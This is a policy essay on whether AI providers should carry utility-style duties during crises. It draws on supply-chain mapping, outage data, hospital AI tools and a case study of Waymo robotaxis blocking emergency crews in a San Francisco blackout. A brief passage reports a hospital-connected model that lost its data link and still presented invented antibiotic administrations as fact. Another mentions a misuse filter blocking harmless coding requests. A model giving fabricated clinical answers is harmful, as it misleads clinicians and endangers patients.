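# Should Providers of Critical AI Services Carry Utility-Style Duties During Crises?

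## What would a crisis duty ask of an AI provider?

Governments have long placed special duties on businesses the public cannot easily do without. A railway must carry any passenger who pays the fare, and a power company must connect the homes in its territory and repair its lines after a storm. Hospitals, emergency call centres and transport services now use artificial intelligence in their work, which raises the question of whether its providers should have similar duties in an emergency.

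An AI provider is the company that runs an AI model or an AI-driven service and answers requests to it. It may never deal with the people who need help, because it often serves them through a dependent operator, an organisation such as a hospital that builds the provider's service into its own work. A crisis, whether a disaster, a war, a cyberattack or a large outage, increases the need for the service, cuts its supply, or does both at once. How much a legal duty could achieve depends on where in this arrangement the service fails, and why.

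### The chain behind an AI service

Few AI services come from a single company. Semiconductor firms such as Nvidia and TSMC design and make the chips. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure fill data centres with them and rent out the computing power. Model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use that power to train and run large general-purpose models. They sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. Application builders turn the model into a product, which a hospital or a bank then gives its staff to use.

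In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model providers, gathered more than 13,000 public documents and found ties among about 9,700 organisations, not counting private deals. They describe the supply chain as a network rather than a line because one firm often holds several places in it. They also worry about chokepoints, where a handful of firms control a flow of chips, computing power or models and a local shock can spread through the whole system.

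A model provider can itself depend on a supplier. Anthropic uses a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, whose Nvidia chips belong to SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, according to *Colossus 1*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's data-centre directory. SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), states that under the wider deal Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and either side may end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Any promise Anthropic makes to a hospital about next year therefore depends partly on a contract to which the hospital is not a party.

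The innovation institute at Duke University Health System in North Carolina built Scout, a tool inside the hospital's Epic record system that answers a clinician's question about one patient and cites the chart for each claim. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 users ran 80,465 tasks over 11 months, and that 92.5% of the tasks were for direct patient care. Scout reaches its models through an API, and the study bases its cost estimates on Microsoft's Azure prices for OpenAI models. Each answer therefore needs the patient record, Duke's software, a network connection, the model service and a data centre to work at the same time, and each of these has failed somewhere.

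Duke's own software had a fault that no provider could have prevented. During testing in May 2026, the developers found that if Scout's search component failed partway through a task, Scout might write an answer without evidence. They moved the evidence check to the last step before the answer.

The link to the patient record can also fail, and less visibly. *EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo that connected GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model running on Azure, to hospital data through an in-hospital relay and an encrypted private connection. When the data tools were unavailable, the model sometimes correctly returned an error message, but in one case it listed two antibiotics as given to the patient, taking both names from the examples in its instructions. Staff would have seen an ordinary answer, and a regulator who measured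 continuity by whether answers kept arriving would have counted it as good service.

Connecting to the cloud also causes failures. In a medical benchmark, *Locally-deployed vs. cloud-based AI in healthcare* reports that a cloud-hosted version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 failed to respond 4.6% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a smaller version on a local computer. The local version was less accurate, though, so a hospital relying on one as a backup would get somewhat worse answers.

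*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classifies 156 severe incidents on a model-serving platform at Microsoft between April and June 2025. About 60% began in the inference engine, the software that loads a model and computes its answers. About 20% began in the underlying infrastructure, where causes included faulty machines and late allocation of computing capacity. Data centres are also vulnerable to physical attack. Jabbour's *When data centres become targets* describes how Iranian drones struck Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, disrupting cloud services across the region.

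*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that each party in the AI supply chain generally sees and controls only the parts it manages directly. Hopkins and Klyman (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, go further and argue that these chains lack the modularity and redundancy that would let people isolate a failure and correct it. That looks too strong for the model-serving link, since about 96% of the Microsoft incidents affected only one endpoint, a single address at which a model answers requests. Their argument is stronger across company boundaries.

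### Broken, overloaded or withheld

On the morning of 3 September 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, three of the most widely used AI services, began to fail within eighty minutes of one another. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic, which rents capacity in Memphis, blamed Claude's problems on an infrastructure issue. OpenAI blamed a routing error that it fixed in about half an hour. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports these explanations and notes that no common cause has been publicly confirmed. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that some users suspected a domino effect, in which people shut out of Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

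Separate failures at several AI providers within the same few hours can leave an organisation that depends on them about as badly off as a shared failure, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. A hospital's fallback, its tested way of carrying on without the AI service, is therefore weak if it is just a subscription to a rival model.

For the lawyer the cause matters a great deal, because a service can go missing in a crisis in three quite different ways.

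AI services are routinely disrupted. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, a registry of AI outages, counts 709 disruptions of between one and 24 hours at 17 model vendors from January 2025 to October 2026. That comes to roughly two a month per vendor, at a little over three and a half hours each. The harm depends on how the customer uses the service. Wu estimated that an eight-hour AI disruption cut the number of people releasing new code for automated trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain that day by about a third, while programs already running kept trading as before. Work that uses AI in preparation can wait an afternoon, but a clinician who is using it while admitting a patient has less time to spare.

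An AI service can be overloaded when everything works but more requests arrive than the system can handle. Scout's weekly volume of tokens, the small units of text that models process, tripled in the four weeks after Duke opened it to the whole health system, and the median response time stayed between 33 and 38 seconds. But Duke chose the launch date and had more than nine months of smaller-scale use to learn from. In a flood, a provider would not have that choice or that time to prepare.

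Someone can also withhold an AI service while the machines are running and have spare capacity. Providers retire models, and *Cross-interface persistent memory for large language model-assisted radiology research workflows* acknowledges, after a reviewer raised the point, that a tool built on one named model version depends on the vendor's product cycle. Suppliers can change their minds about customers. Musk said of the Memphis deal that his side would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, which *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) called a new form of supply chain risk for Anthropic. Government orders can also interrupt service. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended two models for all users after the United States applied export controls to them.

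A provider can also withhold service one request at a time. When Anthropic brought back one of those models, Fable 5, it added a stricter filter against misuse in cyberattacks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the new filter flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. Blocked requests went to an older model. That trade-off seems reasonable in normal times, but for a hospital's security staff responding to an intrusion, it could amount to a partial loss of service when they most need it.

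Spare machines and repair crews help with a breakdown, but they do little for an overload unless someone has also decided which users get priority. They don't help when a provider deliberately refuses service. The useful protections in that case are notice, a right to object, or a requirement that the provider get permission first.

### Carrier, utility, critical infrastructure

Existing law has three main categories for businesses of special public importance, and people who call for AI to be "regulated like a utility" often conflate them.

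A common carrier is a business that offers to carry people, goods or messages for the public and must serve everyone on fair terms. Railways and telephone networks are the usual examples. The offer to the public creates the obligation, and the carrier need not be a monopoly.

A public utility, such as a local electricity company, supplies an essential service under public regulation of its prices, quality and obligations. The law professor Julie Cohen, in *Public Utility for What?*, finds that scholars use the term for a kind of resource, for a type of regulation, and for the whole set of decisions about how infrastructure should serve the public. Among writers who use it for a kind of resource, some mean natural monopolies, services that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could, and others mean any essential, general-purpose service that people use more or less continuously. Regulators'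 classic tools are controlling rates and requiring utilities to provide access.

Critical infrastructure, as the law defines it, means systems whose failure would seriously harm safety, health, security or the economy. The government's concern is resilience, and the operator answers mainly to the state but may be free to choose its customers and set its prices. Cohen treats this as a separate regime that grew up outside the utility model, because the utility model is good at questions of access and poor at questions of how a system is built and what goes into it. Cohen writes about training data, but the distinction also applies to outages, because a right of access does not help much if the service is down.

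The categories overlap. For example, an electricity company can be both a utility and a critical infrastructure operator. They also apply unevenly across the AI supply chain. Britain announced in 2024 that it would designate data centres as critical national infrastructure, and the European Union's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity covers cloud and data-centre companies, as Jabbour notes. Those rules concern the security and resilience of the buildings and their systems, and do not give a hospital a right to use the AI models that run there.

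### Six duties in place of one

Cohen warns that a vague definition of public utility produces vague prescriptions, and the term "utility-style duties" is also vague. It covers at least six obligations, and a legislature could impose any of them without the others.

| Duty | What the provider must do | Loss it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to serve | Supply anyone who asks and meets reasonable terms | Withheld from a would-be customer |
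| Equal treatment | Give like customers like prices, quality and access | Withheld from, or worsened for, a disfavoured customer |
| Continuity duty | Prepare for disruption, keep running through it and restore service promptly | Broken, and in part overloaded |
| Withdrawal rule | Give notice, or get permission, before ending a service | Withheld from an existing customer |
| Priority scheme | Follow an order of service fixed in advance when capacity runs short | Overloaded |
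| Stand-down duty | Stop, clear out or hand over when continued service would do harm | None: it limits the other five |

Some of these requirements conflict, or seem to. Equal treatment is compatible with a priority scheme because it means treating similar customers alike. A trauma centre and a games studio are not similar, so a published rule that puts the trauma centre first treats nobody unfairly. The conflict between the duty to serve and misuse filters is harder to resolve, because it depends on whether "reasonable terms" include a provider's own judgement of what is too dangerous to answer.

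A continuity duty poses a different problem because the provider may be unable to perform it. Its chips may be in someone else's data centre. The law may also prevent it from maintaining service. After the Gulf drone strikes, an insurance platform in the Emirates needed regulatory approval to move its work abroad temporarily, because local rules required the data to stay in the country. A government that demanded continuity there would also have had to relax its own rule.

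The withdrawal rule is modest. It delays a provider's exit but does not prevent it, and it does not oblige the provider to accept new customers. Private contracts already contain versions of this rule. The 90 days in the SpaceX agreement give Anthropic time to find other computing power, but Anthropic decides how much of that time its own customers get.

Discussions of utility-style duties most often leave out the duty to suspend a service when it can no longer run safely, perhaps because people associate utilities with uninterrupted service. The Keio case shows why a crisis duty should include it, since a model that has lost its link to the patient record and still recommends antibiotics is worse than one that has shut down.

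Suppose a hurricane floods part of North Carolina, and the company that runs the models behind Scout runs short of capacity. A sensible law might require it to keep Duke's service running, give Duke priority over a homework app on the same model, retire no model versions that week, and cut off answers if the model starts to return unsupported doses. The same law could let the company turn away new customers during the storm and charge Duke a different price from a small clinic. Duke would still need its fallback, which is clinicians reading charts themselves. In a randomised trial, Scout cut the time for such tasks by 37.6%, so without it the same work would take about 60% longer, on wards already full of flood patients. The argument for a continuity duty in this case rests on that extra time, since clinicians can read charts without Scout.

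If the company ran driverless taxis instead, it would be offering rides to the public, so the duty to serve and the duty of equal treatment would return to the list. Getting its cars out of the way of fire engines might matter more than keeping them on the road.

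## Which AI services do people depend on in an emergency?

A legal duty to keep an AI service running is justified only where losing the service would quickly leave many people worse off. Much of the AI in emergency work is recent and does tasks that people did by hand a few years ago. Many of those people are still employed there and know how to do the work without it. Dependence therefore varies widely between services, and it can be much greater during a crisis than in normal times.

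### Emergency calls

Americans in danger dial 911 and reach one of several thousand local call centres. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of these centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on responses from 740 emergency communications professionals. That figure includes centres that are only evaluating AI, so the share that an outage would affect is smaller, perhaps much smaller. The respondents also wanted AI to start with routine work, such as transcribing and translating calls and handling non-emergency ones.

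According to CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, AI software transcribes the caller's speech during a live emergency call, picks out words that point to an emergency and shows the call-taker a written alert. Some products transcribe in several languages at once. CISA says this "may reduce response times".

AI that handles non-emergency calls may be critical during a storm. Westcomm Regional Dispatch in Massachusetts is handing such calls to AI in phases, with support for several languages, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). In a storm, people call about fallen trees, power cuts and closed roads, and call-takers don't have to answer the calls that the software handles. If the software fails that day, those calls go back to the people who are answering the emergencies.

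If the AI fails, the call-taker listens and types, and brings in a telephone interpreter where necessary. Call centres regularly have to work through technology failures. In a 2025 survey by NENA, the 911 professional association, and Carbyne, which sells software to call centres, 88% of centres had suffered a technology outage in the past year, up from 75% the year before, according to ISE Magazine's *Burnout, Cyber Vulnerability, and Outdated Technology Threaten Emergency Service Readiness* (2025). Those outages involved every kind of system, and AI was only one possible cause, but they are a decent reason to think that a centre could cope without its transcriber. However, the survey also found unprecedented burnout, and coping would mean more work for staff who are already tired.

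A regulator might struggle to find out which emergency call centres depend on AI. Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

### Hospitals and hurricanes

Some failures of hospital tools are hard to see, but others are obvious. Note-taking software drafts the record of a consultation, and when it breaks, no draft appears and the doctor types the record instead. Failures of scheduling software are also easy to notice, and a clinic can work from the previous day's list for a day or so.

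Decision support is more worrying because its failures can be hard to notice. A tool that warns staff when a patient's readings suggest an infection is silent most of the time, so a nurse cannot easily tell whether it has broken or the patients are stable. Somebody has to check that it is still working, and the company running it will often be the first to know when it fails.

Duke's figures for Scout, its tool for searching patient records, give a rough idea of how much clinicians depend on such software. Scout handled about 240 tasks a day across the health system, or about 30 per user over 11 months. Duke opened it to everyone only late in that period, so current use is heavier than that average. Even so, Scout looks more like a convenience than something clinicians depend on. That may change, because doctors who train with such a tool may never learn to read a long chart quickly without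 it. Fewer doctors would then be able to manage without the tool if it failed after years of working well.

Hurricane forecasting has far higher stakes but depends less on AI. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center compare many models before they issue a forecast. The older models use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will move, which takes large supercomputers. AI models learn from decades of past weather, produce a forecast in minutes, and are now among the best at predicting a storm's track. Losing them would make forecasts less accurate, which could mean evacuating the wrong stretch of coast. But the physics-based models already run every day, so forecasters could keep using those.

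AI weather models also start from an estimate of the current atmosphere that public weather agencies produce using satellites, balloons and aircraft. Without that estimate, AI forecasts would get worse, and so would conventional ones. A legislature worried about hurricane warnings should protect the public instruments first, then the AI provider.

### General models inside other firms

Dependence is hardest to trace when a company's customers do not know that it uses a general model. A help desk may use one to answer questions, and an engineering team may use one to write and repair code. Coding tools deserve more attention than they get in this debate, because an outage at an AI provider can prolong outages elsewhere. If a hospital's booking system failed during such an outage, engineers who normally work with an AI coding assistant would take longer to fix it.

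On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed within hours of one another, and the problems also affected Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, Xinhua reports. In late October, users again had slow responses and failed logins, after several disruptions to ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's developer tools within a week, according to International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?* (2026).

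If everything else kept working, the loss of each service would probably go roughly like this:

| Service | First hour | First day | First week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, translation and sorting of emergency calls | Call-takers type, and some callers wait for an interpreter | Non-emergency calls pile up on the same staff | Overtime and longer queues |
| Hospital note-taking, decision support and scheduling | Doctors type, and a missing alert may pass unnoticed | Notes run late and clinics use old lists | Backlogs and cancelled appointments |
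| AI hurricane models | Very little, since full forecasts come out every six hours | Forecasters lean on physics-based models | Less accurate tracks for any storm that forms |
| General models inside firms | Automated tasks stall | Staff do the urgent work by hand | Firms move to another model and test it again |

In a crisis, other services are disrupted too. Interpreters are hard to reach when a whole region is calling them, and a hospital full of flood victims has no spare staff to type notes. An AI outage that would take a week to hurt anyone in normal times might do so in an afternoon.

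### How often the services fail

Luke Kehoe, an analyst at Ookla, studied 471 days of US reports to Downdetector, the company's website where people report service outages. The reports ran from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. He found six "high-signal disruption days" across four AI apps in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026). A day qualifies when one service draws more than ten times its median number of daily reports over the whole period. Each app is counted separately, so a date on which three apps qualify counts as three days.

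That definition counts days more readily for some apps than for others. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) attributes 39 of the 51 days to Claude, seven to Gemini, three to Microsoft Copilot and two to ChatGPT. Claude drew almost no reports until mid-July 2025, about 40% of the way through the period. Its median is therefore low compared with its normal traffic in 2026, and a fairly ordinary fault among many more users could exceed the threshold. Without Claude, the count for early 2026 is 12, compared with six for all four apps a year earlier. That is still at least a doubling, but much less than the eightfold rise in the headline.

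ChatGPT has the opposite problem. Its ordinary days are so noisy that few of its bad ones qualify, even though it had four of the five biggest days in the data, including one in December 2025 with about 68,000 reports. These problems do not disprove the trend, and Wu's registry of AI outages, which does not rely on complaints, also shows vendors failing about twice a month. But chatbot users file most of the complaints in the data, whereas hospital staff who lose their connection to a model call their own IT desk.

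The providers' own figures are closer to what a dependent operator would experience. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* took them from the companies' status pages in early September 2026. Over the previous 90 days, ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time and claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's chatbot, 99.4%, or about eight and 13 hours of downtime. A hospital or call centre would normally connect through the API instead. OpenAI's API was available 99.94% of the time and Anthropic's 99.5%, or about 78 minutes and nearly 11 hours of downtime. These are averages over all models and customers, so one hospital could have had much more downtime.

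On 1 June 2026, some users could not open Microsoft's Copilot for four hours and 25 minutes, until Microsoft rerouted their requests to working machines, according to CRN's *Microsoft Copilot Outage Disrupts Users, Company Investigates*. On 11 June, users lost access to Copilot Chat and the Office web portal for just under two hours, though Copilot inside Microsoft Teams kept working. Downdetector reports rose from 257 to 1,878 in 45 minutes, according to CRN's *Microsoft Copilot Outage Hits Users Again This Month*. Microsoft's service alert, *MO1387691* (2026), attributes the 11 June outage to an update the company had recently released, and engineers fixed the problem by reversing it.

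The September failures involved more companies at once. Outages at a single AI provider are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that it was unusual for Claude, OpenAI and Grok to go down together. According to the companies' logs, Claude's main incident ran from 13:26 to 16:16 UTC and OpenAI's from 14:58 to 16:55, an overlap of 78 minutes. Some Grok services were out for about three and a half hours.

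Anthropic's API failed along with its apps, while OpenAI reported problems with parts of ChatGPT and Codex, so a hospital that connected directly to OpenAI's models may have noticed nothing that morning. Google posted no outage notice for Gemini, although Downdetector collected about 500 reports of problems with it.

Much of the press coverage blamed Microsoft's Azure cloud, particularly its East US region, where all three services rent computing power. Notebookcheck found no entry for that region on that day in Azure's official incident history. Cloud failures do sometimes disrupt AI services. Only days earlier, Anthropic had traced a problem with two of its products to "an upstream cloud provider", and failures at Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in October 2025 had also affected users of AI apps.

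A much larger wave of failures came in November 2026, and AI services were not at the centre of it. Microsoft, Chase bank, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, all had outages within days of each other. *'The whole internet screams at once'* (Gioino, 2026) puts the total at 6.4 million American reports to Downdetector in one week. Ookla's study of AI apps and cloud services had counted 3.72 million reports in 471 days. The weekly total covers services of every kind, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that outages outside AI affected the public more.

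The outages seem to have had separate causes. Downdetector's research chief called the cluster "a bit of a coincidence", while Senator Mark Warner blamed a rush to patch software. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) judged that the outages were probably unconnected, though the weaknesses behind them might not be. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (Associated Press, 2026) traced the grounded flights to a network fault at the FAA. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own failure. AI may still have contributed indirectly, since organisations are hurrying to fix security flaws that AI tools have found, which can cause new faults.

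A law that told providers to hold back routine updates during a crisis might prevent failures like the one on 11 June, when Microsoft broke Copilot with its own update. But some updates close security holes, and a provider that froze every change during a cyberattack would leave those holes open to the attackers.

### The missing evidence of harm

These figures don't show whether an AI outage has ever hurt anyone, because Downdetector counts complaints and the status pages record minutes of downtime. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, treats the harm on 3 September as users' loss of access to the services. The November failures locked people out of bank accounts and kept them off flights, a more concrete loss than any in the AI outage data.

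A lack of reported harm is weak evidence that AI outages are harmless, because hardly anyone is in a position to notice the harm. A dispatcher who loses a transcript for ten minutes probably just types notes instead, and no one records the interruption. No one can tell from a single call that an ambulance arrived two minutes later than it otherwise would have.

Call centres log the time of each call and each dispatch, so researchers could test whether an AI outage delays ambulances by comparing dispatch times during the outage with those in the same hours of other weeks. Wu did something similar for programmers who work on the Ethereum blockchain. Until someone does this for ambulances, the case for crisis duties rests on reasoning about how people use AI tools and on an expectation that they will use them more.

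### A test of criticality

A service is critical enough to justify crisis duties if it meets four conditions:

1. Its loss does serious harm before the provider is likely to restore it.
2. Nothing else on hand does nearly the same job.
3. Many people lose it at once.
4. The organisations that use it have no fallback that they have tested.

The average AI disruption in Wu's registry lasts a little over three and a half hours, so the first condition requires harm within a few hours. The second and fourth conditions differ because a substitute only has to exist, while staff must have practised a fallback. For example, a telephone interpreting service is a substitute for AI translation, but it is a call centre's fallback only if the night staff know the number and have used it.

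Live translation of emergency calls meets the first condition, since a caller whose house is on fire has only minutes. Human interpreters can replace it on a normal day, but they are a poor substitute when a whole region needs them at once. Whether it meets the third condition depends more on the vendor than on the tool. Few people are affected if one centre loses translation, but an outage at a company that supplies centres in a dozen states could cut off all of them at the same time. Some centres may have a tested fallback, but a large vendor probably has some customers without one, and its service is critical for them.

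Searching patient records is a closer call. Clinicians can read the chart without Scout, and the extra time is a nuisance on an ordinary day but could be dangerous on full wards. So the service fails the test in a normal week and may pass it in a disaster. This makes it harder for a regulator to set a fixed list, though the duties would apply only in a disaster.

Copilot Chat meets the third condition, because a huge number of office workers use it, but it fails the overall test. Most of what they do with it can wait until the afternoon, and on 11 June they could open Copilot in Teams instead. After the outage earlier that month, Corey Kirkendoll, who runs a Texas company that sells Microsoft services, sensibly concluded that customers should never let one vendor become their single point of failure. Customers can follow that advice without a statute. A law that used the number of users as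 its threshold would cover Copilot and could easily miss the translation tool.

The fourth condition is flawed because the customer controls whether it is met. A hospital could make its supplier's service critical by never practising without it, and the supplier would then carry a duty that the hospital's neglect had created. It seems fairer to make the hospital responsible for a fallback first, and to limit the provider's duty to what no reasonable fallback could replace.

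Even where the fallback is good, staff have to know when to switch to it, and the provider can do more about that than anyone else. On 3 September, complaints on Downdetector jumped before the official notices appeared, so a call centre that watched only the status pages would have learned of the failure later than ordinary chatbot users.

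## What happened when San Francisco's robotaxis met a blackout?

On 20 December 2025, a driverless taxi in San Francisco delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, according to times in the city's dispatch records. The taxi belonged to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Nobody has shown that a chatbot outage ever delayed an ambulance. Chatbot users suffer when they lose the service, but fire crews, paramedics and bus passengers in San Francisco were harmed because Waymo's cars stayed on the road.

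### An evening without traffic lights

A fire at a substation of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the local utility, cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the city. Traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car first sends a request to a remote assistant, a human worker who confirms that it is safe to go, and the car doesn't move until the answer arrives.

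According to Waymo's (2026) filing to state regulators, some traffic signals were out by noon, and its cars coped well for several hours. At about 3 pm the company began calling cars in because some of its own facilities had lost power. Around 5 pm, requests to remote assistants rose far above their usual volume. Replies slowed, and some cars sat at dark junctions waiting for answers. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

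Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. A small team can support thousands of cars if they need help at different times, but in the blackout hundreds ran into the same difficulty at once. Waymo later told city officials that it had about 70 remote assistants for some 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). For illustration, if 70 assistants each cleared one request a minute while 80 new requests came in, 300 requests would be waiting after half an hour, and a car that stopped then would wait more than four minutes.

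### The ambulance and the fire crews

The fullest account of the harm is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The agency runs the city's buses and trains, known as Muni, and it also wrote on behalf of the police, fire and emergency management departments. Fire department records show three cases in which Waymo cars got in the way:

- At 2:20 pm the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it so that other crews could get in.
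- At 5:14 pm dispatchers sent out an ambulance, and a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when someone would come.
- At 5:32 pm the city sent crews to a fire near Grant Avenue and messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area. A Waymo then blocked Grant Avenue completely and held up one of the crews. A dispatcher who was on hold with Waymo by 5:45 was still on hold at 5:53.

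The substation case happened almost three hours before the surge in requests, so the queue probably did not cause it. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that during the Grant Avenue fire, Mayor Daniel Lurie gave up on the hotline and texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 pm. The city did not report what happened to the patient waiting for the ambulance.

Waymo's hotline added to the work of dispatchers who were already busy. Emergency operators took about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department's calls rose by 58%. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes.

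Suspending the service did not clear the cars from the streets. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, with the largest number between 6 and 8 pm. Suspended cars still had to park or return to a depot, and that night they had to drive through junctions where the traffic lights were out. A stand-down duty that only required a company to stop taking bookings would not have addressed the incidents during those two peak hours.

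### Vehicles or stoppages?

Several accounts, including KQED's and a public hearing summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, put the number of stalled robotaxis at more than 1,500. That cannot be right, since Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo had only hundreds of cars in the city. The figure counts stops rather than cars. Waymo's filing lists 1,593 "stoppage events" among the 829 cars that drove in the blackout area at some point between noon and 11 pm, or just under two per car. The state defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help.

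The figure of 1,593 probably overstates the trouble, even as a count of stops. Waymo notes that it may include cars caught in ordinary congestion, and over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve the car. SFCTA counts at least 63 of these manual retrievals. Waymo told KQED that it knew of 62 by its own roadside staff or tow trucks, plus two cars that first responders moved. City records show first responders moving cars in at least four incidents, and the city thinks its records miss many more.

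The most useful figure would be how long each car blocked the road, because a two-minute stop and a 40-minute stop count the same in the total. Waymo gives the state detailed reports on stoppages but claims confidentiality, so San Francisco cannot see them.

### What Waymo admitted

Waymo was slow to release even the totals. At a state regulators' conference on 9 January, its representative, Jack Stoddard, acknowledged that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". Citing trade secrets, he declined to say how many cars had stalled or to give a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later the company voluntarily published the totals but reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future.

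San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, held its own hearing on 2 March. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, took full responsibility for the "communication gaps" and called the company's delay in contacting the city unacceptable. Waymo's representatives also accepted that first responders should not have to move its cars. They would not say how long the cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have more surge capacity. According to SFCTA, they also declined to disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars. The figures KQED reported imply one assistant for every 43 cars at best, with all 70 on duty at once.

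Cooper also explained why Waymo had not stopped sooner. Its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations, so it did not cancel trips already under way, The Voice of San Francisco reports. PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had also been too optimistic. These are respectable reasons, and they show how a continuity duty could do harm. A law requiring Waymo to keep carrying passengers in a crisis would have given it another reason to keep its cars on the road.

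Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act earlier. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. Company representatives told the supervisors that Waymo had improved its staffing for large incidents, given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for prioritizing problems.

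Waymo's software change removes some of the human checks it had added for safety. That is probably a good trade, since its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but it solves only the problem this blackout exposed. An earthquake could take down the phone network along with the lights, and a car that needs help may not be able to reach anyone. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in remarks carried by LexisNexis that regulators should demand "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly".

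The day before the hearing, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Better handling of dark traffic lights would presumably not have helped there.

### Answer the phone and get out of the way

In California the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use the roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the carrying of passengers in them. The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, partly to put into effect AB 1777, a state law of 2024. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes four requirements that bear on emergencies:

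- The company must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials may declare a restricted zone, and within two minutes of the message the company must direct its cars to leave.
- First responders must have access to a manual override, so that they can move a car themselves.
- If cars break the rules on restricted zones, the DMV may restrict or suspend the company's permit.

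The DMV is phasing in the rules. On 1 July 2026, the statute began requiring a two-way voice link in each car and the emergency phone line.

The two-minute rule gives a company two minutes to instruct its cars to leave or avoid an area. Cars already inside must leave, but the two-minute deadline does not apply to their departure. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department rewrote its definition of an avoidance area after commenters objected that the draft went further than the statute. The definition now requires a company to "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area.

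These rules would have helped in December, though not equally. The 30-second answer rule would have spared dispatchers most of their time on hold, provided Waymo had enough staff to meet it during a surge. But the fire department's deputy chief, Patrick Rabbitt, told the supervisors that remote operators sometimes cannot move the car. The override solves that, but it makes firefighters move the cars themselves, which the city had complained about.

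On Grant Avenue, Waymo would have had to order its cars away by 5:34 pm, instead of getting a message it could treat as advice. That might have kept the car out of the street, but it would have helped less with a car already stuck at a junction, waiting for a remote assistant.

The DMV's most useful new power may be the power to limit the size of a company's fleet, or where and in what weather it operates, when public safety requires it. The queue in December grew with the number of cars, so a limit on fleet size addresses the cause. The DMV could raise the limit as the company showed that it could handle a surge.

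### The utilities commission

The CPUC had already opened a new proceeding on robotaxi rules in August 2025. After the blackout, it questioned Waymo and took evidence from San Francisco. The city wanted the state to go beyond a hotline and require companies to have emergency plans that grow with the size of their fleets, to consult local agencies about those plans, and to test them in joint exercises. Waymo answered that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the proceeding needed to address.

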